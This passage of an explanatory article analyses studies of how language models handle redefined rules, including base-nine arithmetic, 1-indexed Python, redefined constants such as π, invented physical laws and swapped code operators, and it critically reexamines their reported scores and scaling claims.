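| Model | Check, base nine | Implied score on the discriminating half | Best score on the sums |
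|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 80% | 38.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.0% | 54% | 9.8% |
| PaLM-2 | 53.5% | 7% | 2.2% |
| Claude 1.3 | 47.5% | about 0% | 0.9% |

The inference still holds for GPT-4 after the correction. If GPT-4 had handled each of the two columns correctly 80% of the time, it would have got about 64% of the sums right, well above its actual score. The comparison is rough, though, because the check's prompt also included an instruction to count through the preceding numbers, which the prompt for the sums lacked.

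Claude and PaLM-2 essentially failed the check. Wu and colleagues accept that a low check score makes the comparison harder to interpret, but argue that a drop from near-perfect to near-zero is still evidence of skills tied to the default condition. This argument is not very persuasive for base nine, because every sum has a different answer in base ten, so a model that added in base ten throughout would show the same drop.

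The drawing task shows more clearly that a model can pass the check but fail the task, because both happen in the same picture. The researchers asked for code that draws an object with a line above it, with the whole picture turned upside down. When drawing a house and a penguin, GPT-4 moved the line correctly but left the object upright.

### Counting positions from one

The programming tasks used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that positions in a list or a piece of text are numbered from 1 instead of 0. In Python, position 4 of "qrstu" is "u", and in ThonPy it is "t". The prompt explained the change at length and gave more than a dozen correct examples.

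For example, suppose a program sorts "ab" and "ba" by the letter at position 1. Python uses the second letter and puts "ba" first, while ThonPy uses the first letter and puts "ab" first. Unlike a swap of two Python names, this change can't be undone by a single replacement throughout the program. Subtracting 1 from every position fails, for instance, because Python's dictionaries, which look up values by label, keep their old behaviour.

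On 113 test cases whose output differs between the two languages, GPT-4's accuracy was 73.5% for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy. The comprehension check used lookups like the one in "qrstu", placed after the main program in the same prompt. GPT-4 got 90.9% of them right. GPT-3.5 got only 25.9% right, so it may well have scored 10.6% on the main task because it didn't understand the rule.

In program writing, the measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on which problems are counted. On all 164 problems, GPT-4 solved 87.4% in Python and 68.2% in ThonPy on the first try, a drop of about 19 points. On the 53 problems where the original Python solution would fail in ThonPy, it solved 82.5% in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy, a drop of 42 points.

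### False premises and unchanged connectives

In the logic task, the model had to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The researchers rewrote the premises of 81 problems to contradict common sense. In their example, the premises are "All corgis are reptiles" and "All reptiles are plants", and the conclusion is "All corgis are plants". The conclusion follows from the premises, although all three sentences are false. The researchers told the model in the prompt to use no outside knowledge.

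This task tests whether false statements disturb a model's use of the ordinary rules, not whether the model can follow redefined ones. "All" still means all, and every connective keeps its usual truth table. The inference about corgis has the same form as one about corgis, mammals and animals, so a model could put the sensible words back, reason as usual and get the right answer, as Wu and colleagues point out. Swapping AND and OR does change the rules, so a model could do well on one task and badly on the other.

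GPT-4 fell from 80 correct answers to 67, although it passed 97.4% of the comprehension checks, which asked whether the original or the rewritten premise was true. This fall is probably exaggerated, because the researchers chose problems where GPT-4 considered every premise true and where its opinion of the conclusion matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore have answered correctly from opinion alone when given the original premises. A separate analysis of 1,204 unaltered problems, which avoids this selection, also found that the models did better when they considered more of the premises true.

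### Is the changed task just harder?

One objection is that base nine is harder for people too. Wu and colleagues tried to choose changes that keep the difficulty about the same, but they concede that this isn't always possible and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 has an extra digit to learn. Musicians often find a note in an unusual key by recalling it in a familiar key and shifting it, which adds a step.

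They reply that people may do worse under time pressure but could manage the changed tasks with enough time to think and revise. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test people. They suggest that the in-context examples gave the models something like extra time. A gap remained even with the examples, but seeing an example isn't really the same as having time to check one's own work.

Comparing the two bases gives a stronger answer. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Carrying at eight is not obviously easier than carrying at nine, and base 9 is closer to base 10, but base 8 is much more common in computing, and so presumably in the training text. Familiarity can therefore explain the gap of almost 60 points more easily than difficulty can.

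A second objection is that the result is trivial because any learner does better at what it has practised. Wu and colleagues answer that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base. GPT-4 fell short of this demanding standard, which shows that its skill was partly tied to base ten, but not that it was merely reciting. Sixteen worked examples raised its base-nine accuracy from 39% to 88%, which would be hard to explain if it had no general procedure. Wu and colleagues also found that models that do better under default conditions usually do better under changed ones, and they similarly conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

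### Later tests

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, appeared after this study. The later tests below use similar but not identical tasks, so they show only roughly how far the gap has closed.

The closest study is *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They tested eight reasoning models with downloadable weights, from 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10. The numbers had one to ten digits, the prompt stated when to carry, and each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-ten addition problem at least once, even with ten digits. In base-seven multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts.

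The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, got 8% of three-digit base-seven additions right on its first attempt but solved 98% at least once in 32 attempts, so it could evidently produce the right answer, but not reliably. The length limit of 10,240 tokens may partly explain the trouble with multiplication, since the average answer in base seven already took 7,391. Long multiplication in base seven is also much harder than the two-digit sums that GPT-4 failed on.

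Other recent tests changed facts or rules instead of number bases:

- *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When the problems stated rules contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7B model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3B model.
- *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested newer models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, on logic in invented worlds. On syllogisms, which are short arguments like the one about corgis, a chain of thought always improved on a direct answer, but in-context examples did not help every model.
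- *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered real-world facts in databases. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing when a question only required reading one cell, but it lost 10 points on questions of medium difficulty and 19 on the hardest, where it fell from 77.0% to 58.1%.

The database result has the same pattern as GPT-4's base-nine results. Reading one altered cell is much like a comprehension check, and the newer model does it perfectly. Its accuracy drops only when it has to use the altered fact over several steps.

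*The Illusion of What If* (2026) suggests the same about larger models. It asked open-ended questions about the consequences of a changed premise, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62. "Premise drift" was a less common error (14.5%) than a gap in the chain of causes (49.3%). These questions are far more open-ended than arithmetic, so the score can't be compared with the 2023 figures.

These results don't show that the strongest 2026 models still fail at two-digit addition in base nine, and such failures would be surprising given what GPT-4 managed with 16 examples. A high score would also be weaker evidence than in 2023. Wu and colleagues released their sums and prompts, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses a dataset with the same five bases, so newer models' training data may include many such sums. A new test would be more informative if it used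 a base that no benchmark uses or shuffled the order of the digits.

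## Redefining pi, units of measure and the laws of motion

The value of π appears in training text far more often than sums in base nine do. Larger models generally recall such common facts better, so they might also be less likely to follow a redefinition of them. Researchers have tested this by giving new values to π, the speed of light and the length of a minute. Among models from 2022 and earlier, larger ones followed these redefinitions less often. The evidence for later models is much weaker than it first appears.

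### The Redefine task

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as their size or training compute increases. This pattern, called inverse scaling, is unusual because larger models do better on most tasks. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the contest, received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no task met their criteria for a higher prize.

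One of the winners was Redefine, submitted by Xudong Shen. It includes the question that redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Each item offers only two answers, the one that follows from the redefinition and the usual one. Every item therefore tests whether the model follows the redefinition, and every wrong answer matches the usual meaning. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers and counted the more probable one as its choice, so the model did not have to write anything.

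Redefine has 1,244 items. To check the answer key, workers from the data-labelling company Surge AI answered a random sample of at least 50 items, with permission to use the internet. They agreed with the key every time. This check matters because a wrong answer key would also make better models look worse. Perfect agreement on 50 items can't rule out a disagreement rate of up to about 6% on the whole set, but every model's error rate was far higher than that.

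The contest covered several series of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each series used the same design in different sizes. In every series, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below 50%. The trends were noisy, so accuracy did not fall with every increase in size.

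### The strong-prior hypothesis

McKenzie and colleagues think the cause is a "strong prior". A prior is the probability a model assigns to an answer before it takes the prompt into account. A very small model may hardly have learned that π begins with 3, so the redefinition has little to overcome. A larger model gives the digit 3 a much higher probability, which the same instruction has to outweigh.

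Larger models also get better at using their prompts, which should help them follow a redefinition. The hypothesis therefore predicts inverse scaling only where models' tendency to use the old meaning grows faster than their ability to use the new one. McKenzie and colleagues put three other winning tasks in the same group. In one of them, Memo Trap, the model is asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to prefer "fonder".

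The smallest models may score well only because they tend to repeat what they have just processed. The prompt contains the new answer, 4, as part of the number 462, but it doesn't contain the old answer, 3. A useful control would mention 462 without redefining π, for example as the number of a bus. If the small models still chose 4, their success on Redefine would be weak evidence that they follow definitions.

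### Redefine on a larger model

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on all 11 winning tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest. On six of the tasks, accuracy fell at first as the models got larger and then rose, which the researchers call U-shaped scaling. Redefine was one of the four tasks on which accuracy did not recover.

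The researchers also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, with and without written reasoning. The table shows PaLM's accuracy on Redefine:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| One example, chosen at random for each item | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| One example, the same for every item | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
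| The same example with reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

Without an example, the largest model chose the new meaning 44.1% of the time, less often than the usual one. Random guessing on 1,244 items would rarely differ from 50% by more than three percentage points, so the result shows a real but modest bias towards the usual meaning.

A single random example raised the largest model's accuracy by 25 points, and accuracy no longer fell with model size. The example with reasoning included an instruction to view numbers as text and do no computation, followed by a question about the first digit of 998+109. The reasoning gave the answer as 9, although the sum, 1107, begins with 1. With this prompt, accuracy rose with model size, but mainly because the 1B model did badly. The 540B model scored only six points higher than it did with the same example without reasoning.

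The scoring also changed in that condition. The models had to write out their reasoning and end with an answer that matched the key exactly, which is harder for a 1B model than choosing between two options. Even the 540B model's best result, 71.4%, only equals the 1B model's score with no help.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wei and colleagues reported that Redefine still showed inverse scaling with one example. They later traced this to an error in the contest's first data release, and the trend disappeared when they used the corrected data.

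Wei and colleagues suggest that U-shaped scaling occurs because some tasks contain an easier "distractor task". Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models ignore it. In Redefine, the distractor task would be using the symbol's common meaning. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it. It fits Redefine rather poorly, because the 1B model scored 71.5%, well above guessing.

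A strong prior does not determine whether accuracy will recover in larger models. On Memo Trap, PaLM's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 31.0% and then rose to 40.2% at the largest size, while on Redefine it kept falling.

PaLM and most of the contest's models were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so they may not have treated "Redefine π as 462" as a command. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model also did worse than the smallest in the contest's instruction-trained series. Researchers have also found inverse scaling in program code with swapped function names.

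### Fifteen constants and sixteen units

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended the idea to 19 chat models, including Meta's Llama 3, several Mistral models and Anthropic's Claude up to 3.7 Sonnet. They redefined 15 constants, such as π, the speed of light and the square root of 2, and 16 units of measure. Each constant received five new values, which in the case of π were:

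| Type of redefinition | New value of π |
|---|---|
| Assignment, close to the usual value | 4.5 |
| Assignment, far from it | 500 |
| Assignment, unrealistic | −10 |
| Swap with a constant of similar size | φ, the golden ratio (about 1.618) |
| Swap with a very different constant | Planck's constant (about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴) |

The "swaps" go in only one direction. The prompt redefines π as Planck's constant but leaves Planck's constant unchanged, so this is simpler than exchanging AND and OR. For units, the researchers used only assignments, such as defining a minute as 100 seconds, 500 million seconds or −50 seconds.

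The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the easiest asked for its first non-zero digit, the next for π multiplied by 3, and the hardest for the surface area of the Earth. Models either wrote their own answers or chose from four options.

The area of a sphere is 4πr², and the Earth's radius is about 6,371 km. With the usual π, the Earth's area is about 510 million square kilometres. If π is redefined as −10, the formula gives about −1.6 billion square kilometres. If π is redefined as Planck's constant, it gives about 10⁻²⁵ square kilometres, an area that a few atoms would cover.

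Stringli and colleagues first asked each question without a redefinition and recorded the correct answers. They then asked it again with the redefinition and classed each response as anchored, correct or completely wrong. An anchored response gives the answer that was right before the redefinition, such as 510 million square kilometres for the question about the Earth. Blank answers and refusals counted as completely wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the 19 models tested, compared the responses with the answer key.

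### Anchoring in the Llama models

The researchers tabulated anchoring for the unrealistic assignments and the swaps with very different constants. The Llama 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, gave anchored responses at these rates:

| Redefinition | Question | Format | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | First digit | Free | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Assignment | One calculation | Free | 0% | 0% | 0% |
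| Assignment | Several steps | Free | 13% | 13% | 27% |
| Assignment | Several steps | Four options | 33% | 40% | 53% |
| Swap | First digit | Free | 20% | 33% | 27% |
| Swap | One calculation | Free | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| Swap | Several steps | Free | 20% | 33% | 53% |
| Swap | Several steps | Four options | 20% | 73% | 93% |

The Llama models almost never anchored on easy questions when the prompt gave a number, even one as unusual as −10. They anchored most on the hardest questions after a swap, where the rate rose steeply with model size. Each percentage comes from only 15 questions, so the last row represents 3, 11 and 14 anchored responses.

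Stringli and colleagues suggest explanations for two of these differences. Including the usual answer among the four options may make the model more likely to give it. A swap mentions a second familiar constant, which may lead the model to use more of what it has learned about both.

They conclude that larger models show "diminishing reasoning flexibility". But there is a simpler reason why a larger model might give more anchored responses.

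### Whether larger models really adapt less

The researchers count a response as anchored only if the model answered the question correctly before the redefinition. A model that can't work out the Earth's surface area therefore can't be counted as anchoring on that question. Weaker models answer fewer of the original questions correctly, so their anchoring rates will be lower even if they are no better at following redefinitions.

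In practice, the researchers seem to have counted any response that matched the usual answer. On the hardest swaps and questions, Mistral Large gave 11 anchored responses in free form, although it had answered only 8 of the 15 questions correctly without a redefinition. Cohere's Command Light gave two, although it had answered none correctly. But a model usually has to be able to work out the usual answer to give it in free form, so the problem remains.

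Readers can check this for the Llama models on the hardest swaps and questions in free form using the published figures. The numbers of correct and completely wrong responses can be calculated from the refusal rates, which Stringli and colleagues report separately.

| Out of 15 questions | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a redefinition | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Anchored after it | 3 | 5 | 8 |
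| Correct after it | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Completely wrong, including refusals | 11 | 5 | 5 |

As a share of the questions each model could originally answer, anchoring was 38% for the 8B model, 42% for the 70B model and 73% for the 405B model. This correction removes nearly all of the difference between the two smaller models. The 405B model's rate is still much higher, but with so few questions, a gap as large as the one between its 8 of 11 and the 8B model's 3 of 8 would appear by chance about 14% of the time. The comparison is also rough because the paper does not show whether the anchored responses came from questions the model had originally answered correctly.

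The numbers of correct responses are more informative, and they do not decline with model size. The 8B model followed the redefinition once, the 70B model five times and the 405B model twice.

The same goes for the 20%, 73% and 93% in the four-option format. A model that picked at random would choose the usual answer about a quarter of the time, so the 8B model's 20% does not suggest that it had set the usual value aside. Only one of its 15 responses was correct. Of the 405B model's 15 responses, 14 were anchored, so at most one was correct. The largest and smallest models therefore followed the redefinition about equally rarely, but the largest nearly always gave the usual answer, while the smallest mostly gave some other wrong answer or refused.

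In tests by Stringli and colleagues, larger models generally gave more correct responses after a redefinition, even though anchoring also increased. On Redefine, by contrast, accuracy fell as PaLM grew.

They report that larger models anchor more on units too, but the trend is less consistent there. On the hardest questions with four options and unrealistic assignments, the rates for the three Llama models were 50%, 63% and 31%, with the largest model anchoring least. In free form, the rates were 25%, 13% and 25%.

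Results from two versions of Claude are also evidence against the idea that more capable models anchor more. On four-option questions with the hardest swaps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchored 73% of the time and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%. The newer model answered slightly more of the original questions correctly in free form, 14 of 15 against 13. On units, it gave no anchored responses in any tabulated condition.

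Stringli and colleagues also compared accuracy without a redefinition to anchoring after one across all 19 models. For the hardest swaps and questions, the correlation was 0.67 with free-form answers and 0.75 with four options. They take this to mean that better reasoners hold on to their prior knowledge more. However, one would also expect a positive correlation if models can only anchor on answers they can work out. On the easier questions about assigned values, where working out an answer takes little skill, the correlation was mostly negative, so better models tended to anchor less.

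### Questions that do not name the constant

Another problem is that 11 of the 15 hardest questions about constants never mention the constant that the prompt has redefined. The question about the Earth does not contain the symbol π, and another asks for the diagonal of a square with sides 5 units long, after the prompt redefines the square root of 2.

"Redefine π as −10" can either change what the symbol π stands for or ask the model to imagine a world in which circles and spheres have different proportions. If only the symbol changes, the Earth keeps its surface area, just as it would if we wrote the usual formula with another letter, so 510 million square kilometres is the correct answer. Stringli and colleagues count that answer as anchored because they intend the second reading, but their prompt contains only the one-line redefinition, with no explanation of its scope.

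A more capable model might be more likely to settle on the first reading, which would raise its anchoring rate without any failure to follow the rule. Stringli and colleagues did not test this, but the results for units fit it, since the hardest questions about units do name the redefined unit and most models anchored less on them. They suggest instead that models have seen unit conversions less often in calculations. A simple test would be to ask for the Earth's surface area "using the value of π given above".

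The researchers did not test people on these questions. They rely on the perfect agreement among human workers in the Inverse Scaling Prize, but those workers answered questions like the one about the first digit of π. People may well not agree on the surface area of the Earth when π is redefined as Planck's constant.

### Examples, reasoning and refusals

Stringli and colleagues tried each question with a plain prompt, with in-context examples that used redefined values, and with a request to think step by step. On the hardest swaps and questions, half of the models had their lowest anchoring rate with the examples. Asking for step-by-step thinking did not help. The average gap between a model's best and worst prompt was about 16 points, or two to three questions out of 15, which could easily be due to chance.

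Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode reduced anchoring only slightly, and only in some conditions. This is surprising because Andrieu and Sileo found a large gain when they let DeepSeek V4 Flash reason about a stated rule. The ambiguity of the questions may explain the difference. If a model takes the redefinition to affect only the symbol, more reasoning will not change its answer about the size of the Earth.

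Some models refused to use the new values. Averaged over all types of redefinition and question, refusals made up these shares of the completely wrong responses in free form:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.5% | 38.7% | 1.3% |
| Step by step | 35.3% | 9.2% | 0% |
| With examples | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

Stringli and colleagues interpret the larger models' low refusal rate as false confidence. It could just as well mean that these models are more willing to go along with a harmless hypothetical, as the prompt asks. The 8B model's refusals lowered its anchoring rate, since a refusal can't count as an anchored response, but the effect was small. Excluding refusals raises its rate on the hardest four-option questions from 20% to 30%, while the two larger models stay at 73% and 93%.

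### Worlds with different laws of motion

Redefining pi as −10 leaves a model with no coherent world to reason about, because no geometry has circles whose circumference is −10 times their diameter. A world with a different law of motion can be coherent, though. In July 2026, Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three such worlds in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*.

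In the first, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma). A steady push then gives an object a constant speed at once, instead of making it go faster and faster, and the object stops when the push ends. In twice the time, an object dropped from rest falls only twice as far, whereas under the ordinary law it would fall four times as far (without air resistance).

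The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In the third, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity, such as the swing of a pendulum or the temperature of a cup, loses 1% of its value per second.

The prompts never state these laws. The model has to infer them from 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, for example that a block moves at its full pace the instant a steady pull begins. This is not strictly a redefinition test, because a model can fail by not finding the new law, whereas in the tests with π the prompt states the new value.

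Each trial has four stages:

1. Induction: the model proposes rules that explain all the observations.
2. Formulation: it rewrites them with definitions and limits, so that someone else could apply them.
3. Prediction: it uses the rewritten rules to predict what happens in new situations, often with numbers.
4. Review: it checks its earlier work for mistakes.

Every stage runs in a new session and receives only the final text of earlier stages, without the reasoning behind it. A trial passes only if the first three stages pass, including every prediction. In the first two worlds, the rules must also be well organised, with no two rules making the same claim. The review does not count towards the result. Each model had five trials in each world.

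| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotle | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

The models used F = mv better than the totals suggest. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three only because its rules were badly organised. Without the requirement for well-organised rules, the total would be 9 of 15. Claude's two failures came from the second stage, where it dropped or distorted a rule it had stated correctly in the first.

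Zhang reports that Gemini went back to F = ma in four of its five trials. Yet in three of those four, all of its predictions were correct, which is hard to explain if it was using F = ma. A response fails the first stage if it misses any of six conditions or uses a banned word such as "mass" or "gravity", even to say that the idea does not apply. Across all three models, 14 of the 15 trials passed the prediction stage, and none of the 45 numerical predictions had the right direction but the wrong size. So these models could use the unusual law quite reliably, even when they did not state it adequately.

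The ban on words also affected results in the Aristotelian world. In one trial, Claude wrote that it would "not silently import a standard-physics answer" about a falling feather. Zhang counts this as a leak of modern physics because the sentence mentions the modern result. This seems harsh as a test of rule-following, since a model that names the usual answer and sets it aside is following the redefinition. Other failures were more substantial. For instance, in two trials Gemini predicted that an arrow would drop straight down as soon as it left the bow, although one of the observations described arrows that kept flying.

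Decay World gives the clearest signs of anchoring. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. In these errors, the model typically stated correctly that things shrink by a fixed percentage per second, but then calculated with a formula from ordinary physics, most often by assuming that energy was what decayed.

In one of the observations, a weight on a spring swings 10 cm to each side at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, which fits a loss of 1% per second (10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7). In ordinary physics, the spring's energy depends on the square of the swing. If the energy fell by 1% per second, the swing would shrink by only about 0.5% per second and would still be 6.1 cm after 100 seconds. This calculation correctly has the swing shrinking but gives the wrong number. Similarly, GPT-4 could usually count correctly in base nine but often failed to carry at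 nine when adding.

These errors may be partly due to how the hypothetical world is defined. If a pendulum on a string of fixed length swings 1% less far to the side, geometry makes the height it reaches fall by about 2%. Both quantities are measurable, but they can't both lose 1% per second, so it is unclear which ones the rule covers.

The scoring method also accounts for much of the 0 out of 15 total. Each trial had four numerical predictions. A model that gets each one right 62% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right in only about 14% of trials, or two out of 15. The 37 correct predictions out of 60 better reflect how well the models did.

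Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and one from OpenAI, judged the responses, and a person decided the cases where they disagreed. In each world's first human-checked round, the person agreed with Claude in 10 of 12 disagreements for F = mv, but in only 3 of 17 for the Aristotelian world. In Decay World, the OpenAI judge sometimes reported banned words that were not in the response. Nobody checked the cases where both judges agreed, so some shared mistakes may remain.

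The models also usually missed their own errors when reviewing their work. In trials with a failure in the first three stages, they wrongly reported no error in 5 of 6 for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotle and 10 of 15 for Decay World.

Each model had five trials in each world, so the differences between the models could easily be chance, as Zhang acknowledges. The study also didn't include a condition in which the prompt states the law. Adding one would make it a true redefinition test and show how many failures come from not finding the law and how many from not applying it.

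## Swapped function names and operators in program code

If a prompt redefines π as −10, the correct answer for the Earth's surface area is uncertain because it is unclear how far the redefinition reaches. Program code mostly avoids this problem. When a line of Python redefines a function, the rules of the language determine which later lines the change affects, and people who disagree about the result can run the program. Programmers also redefine things in their ordinary work. For example, many languages let them choose what + does for a new type of object.

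### Exchanging two Python functions

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested models on Python programs that begin by exchanging two built-in functions. Normally, `len` returns the length of a text or list, and `print` displays something on the screen. In their simplest example, the first line swaps the two names:

```
len, print = print, len

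def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The last line is a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. The model has to continue the program. If x is the text "cat", the two obvious continuations work out as follows:

| Continuation | What Python does |
|---|---|
| `len(print(x))` | `print` measures "cat" and returns 3, then `len` displays the 3 |
| `print(len(x))` | `len` displays "cat" and returns nothing, then `print` tries to measure the nothing and the program stops with an error |

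The second continuation is what almost any programmer would write without the first line, and the models preferred it.

To build a larger test, the researchers downloaded 559 Python repositories (collections of program files) from the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2022, each with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They randomly chose 1,000 functions that had a docstring and used at least two built-in functions. For each one, they picked two built-in functions and wrote a line of code that swapped their names. The right continuation was then the original code with the two names swapped throughout, and the wrong one was the original code unchanged.

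One item swaps the names `len`, which measures length, and `open`, which opens a file. The correct continuation contains `len(path, 'rb')` where the original had `open(path, 'rb')`. After the swap, the original call raises an error because `open` now measures length and accepts only one input.

A program made these replacements, so a few answers could be wrong. Python code can look up a function using its name written as text, which the program would miss. Miceli-Barone and colleagues consider this rare for built-in functions.

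### Scoring the two continuations

In the main experiment, the researchers scored the models as in the Redefine task, counting the more probable continuation as the model's choice. All the models chose the wrong continuation every time, whereas even the largest PaLM model followed the new meaning on 44% of the Redefine items.

Accuracy was zero for every model, so it could not show a trend with size. The researchers instead used a loss that measures how strongly a model favors the wrong continuation over the right one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the right continuation's probability, after the probabilities of the two continuations are scaled to add up to 1. It is 0.69 when the two are equally probable and about 6.9 when the model gives the wrong continuation 1,000 times the probability of the right one.

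The table gives the correlation between model size and loss, both on a logarithmic scale. A positive number means that larger models assigned relatively more probability to the wrong continuation.

| Model family | Models | Parameters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta OPT | 6 | 0.125–13 billion | 0.94 |
| OpenAI GPT-3 | 4 | 0.35–175 billion | 0.97 |
| OpenAI InstructGPT | 4 | 0.35–175 billion | 0.94 |
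| Salesforce CodeGen, several languages | 4 | 0.35–16 billion | 0.46 |
| Salesforce CodeGen, further trained on Python | 4 | 0.35–16 billion | 0.10 |
| OpenAI Codex | 2 | 12 and 175 billion | −1.00 |
| Google FLAN-T5 | 5 | 0.08–11 billion | 0.01 |

OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT show inverse scaling, but the other families do not. Codex's correlation of −1.00 means very little because it is based on only two points, which always lie on a straight line. Extra training on Python made the CodeGen models worse, as one would expect if more exposure to `len` and `print` strengthens their default meanings.

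In a second experiment, the researchers exchanged functions that are not built into Python. The four GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong continuation, and larger ones more so, but the preference was weaker than with built-in functions, which programmers use more often and more uniformly.

The trend could appear even if larger models pay just as much attention to the first line as smaller ones. Larger models generally predict ordinary code with more confidence, so they would give an unusual continuation a lower probability. Scoring the same two continuations with and without the swap line would show how far the line moves each model towards the right answer, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

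Memorization may also have contributed. The wrong continuations are real code from popular GitHub projects, and the prompts keep the original function names and docstrings. The models were trained on internet text, so a large one may have seen some of these functions word for word. This would make the wrong continuation more likely for reasons largely unrelated to the meaning of `len`.

### Chat models

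The researchers could not get probabilities from the chat models of early 2023, so they showed each model both versions of a program and asked which was more likely to be correct. They asked about every pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second position would not affect the result.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right version less than 4% of the time. Anthropic's Claude and the smaller Claude Instant did so 10–18% of the time, with the larger model doing better. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so all four models had a strong bias towards the usual code. However, the prompt required them to answer with only a number, which left no room for a chain of thought.

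Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried a few conversations by hand. ChatGPT correctly explained that the first line swaps `len` and `print`, yet kept defending `print(len(x))`. Similarly, GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension check in base nine and then got the sum wrong.

GPT-4 eventually applied the swap correctly in the researchers' transcript of a conversation, although they say that it failed there too. It first wrote `print(len(x))`. When the user asked whether this was correct, it changed the answer to `len(x)`, which is also wrong. After one more question, it wrote `len(print(x))` and explained correctly why this works. The user had asked some leading questions but never supplied the answer. This one conversation shows that GPT-4 could sometimes apply the swap when it had a chance to check its work, but not how often it would.

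Another of the hand-made examples swaps `any` and `all`, Python's versions of the quantifiers "some" and "all". The function should return true if all the elements of x are positive and any element of y is negative. After the swap, the code has to use `any` for x and `all` for y. GPT-3.5 used `all` for x and `any` for y, even though the prompt contained two correctly solved examples with `len` and `print`. This is only one item, but tests that swap two quantifiers are rare.

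### A language defined in the prompt

In *PLSemanticsBench*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to act as interpreters, which are programs that run other programs by following the rules of their language. The researchers used a small language similar to C, with whole numbers, true-or-false values, conditions and loops. The prompt includes a formal semantics, a full set of rules for what each part of the language does.

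One change to these rules, the operator swap, exchanges + with −, * with /, < with >, <= with >=, == with !=, and AND with OR. The other replaces operators and keywords such as `while` with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an extinct writing system that is very rare in training text. This version works as a control because the letters have almost no default meaning.

Here is a short program that adds the numbers from 3 down to 1, written for each set of rules. The third version uses simple shapes in place of the Caucasian Albanian letters.

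| Rules | Program, starting with n = 3 and s = 0 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | `while (n > 0) { s = (s + n); n = (n - 1); }` |
| Swapped operators | `while (n < 0) { s = (s - n); n = (n + 1); }` |
| Rare symbols | `◆ (n ▷ 0) { s ◇ (s ⊞ n); n ◇ (n ⊟ 1); }` |

All three programs do the same thing under their own rules. On the first pass through the loop, s becomes 3 and n becomes 2. Then s becomes 5 and n becomes 1, and finally s becomes 6 and n becomes 0, which ends the loop.

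A model that reads the second program with the ordinary meanings gets a different result, n = 3 and s = 0, because 3 is not less than 0 and the loop never starts. If a model applies only half of the swap, reading < as > but leaving + and − alone, n grows to 4, 5, 6 and so on, and the loop never ends.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the program text changes. It describes rewriting the programs to match the swapped rules, as in the table, but a later version says they stay identical. The results are easier to interpret if the researchers rewrote the programs. With unchanged text, the swapped rules would make `n > 0` mean `n < 0`, so many loops would never start and the correct answers would often be trivial.

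### Results for reasoning and non-reasoning models

The main task was to predict the final value of every variable, and one wrong value made the whole answer wrong. The table shows accuracy on 162 human-written programs with a median length of 19 lines.

The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, called K and small-step (SS), and tested each model with both.

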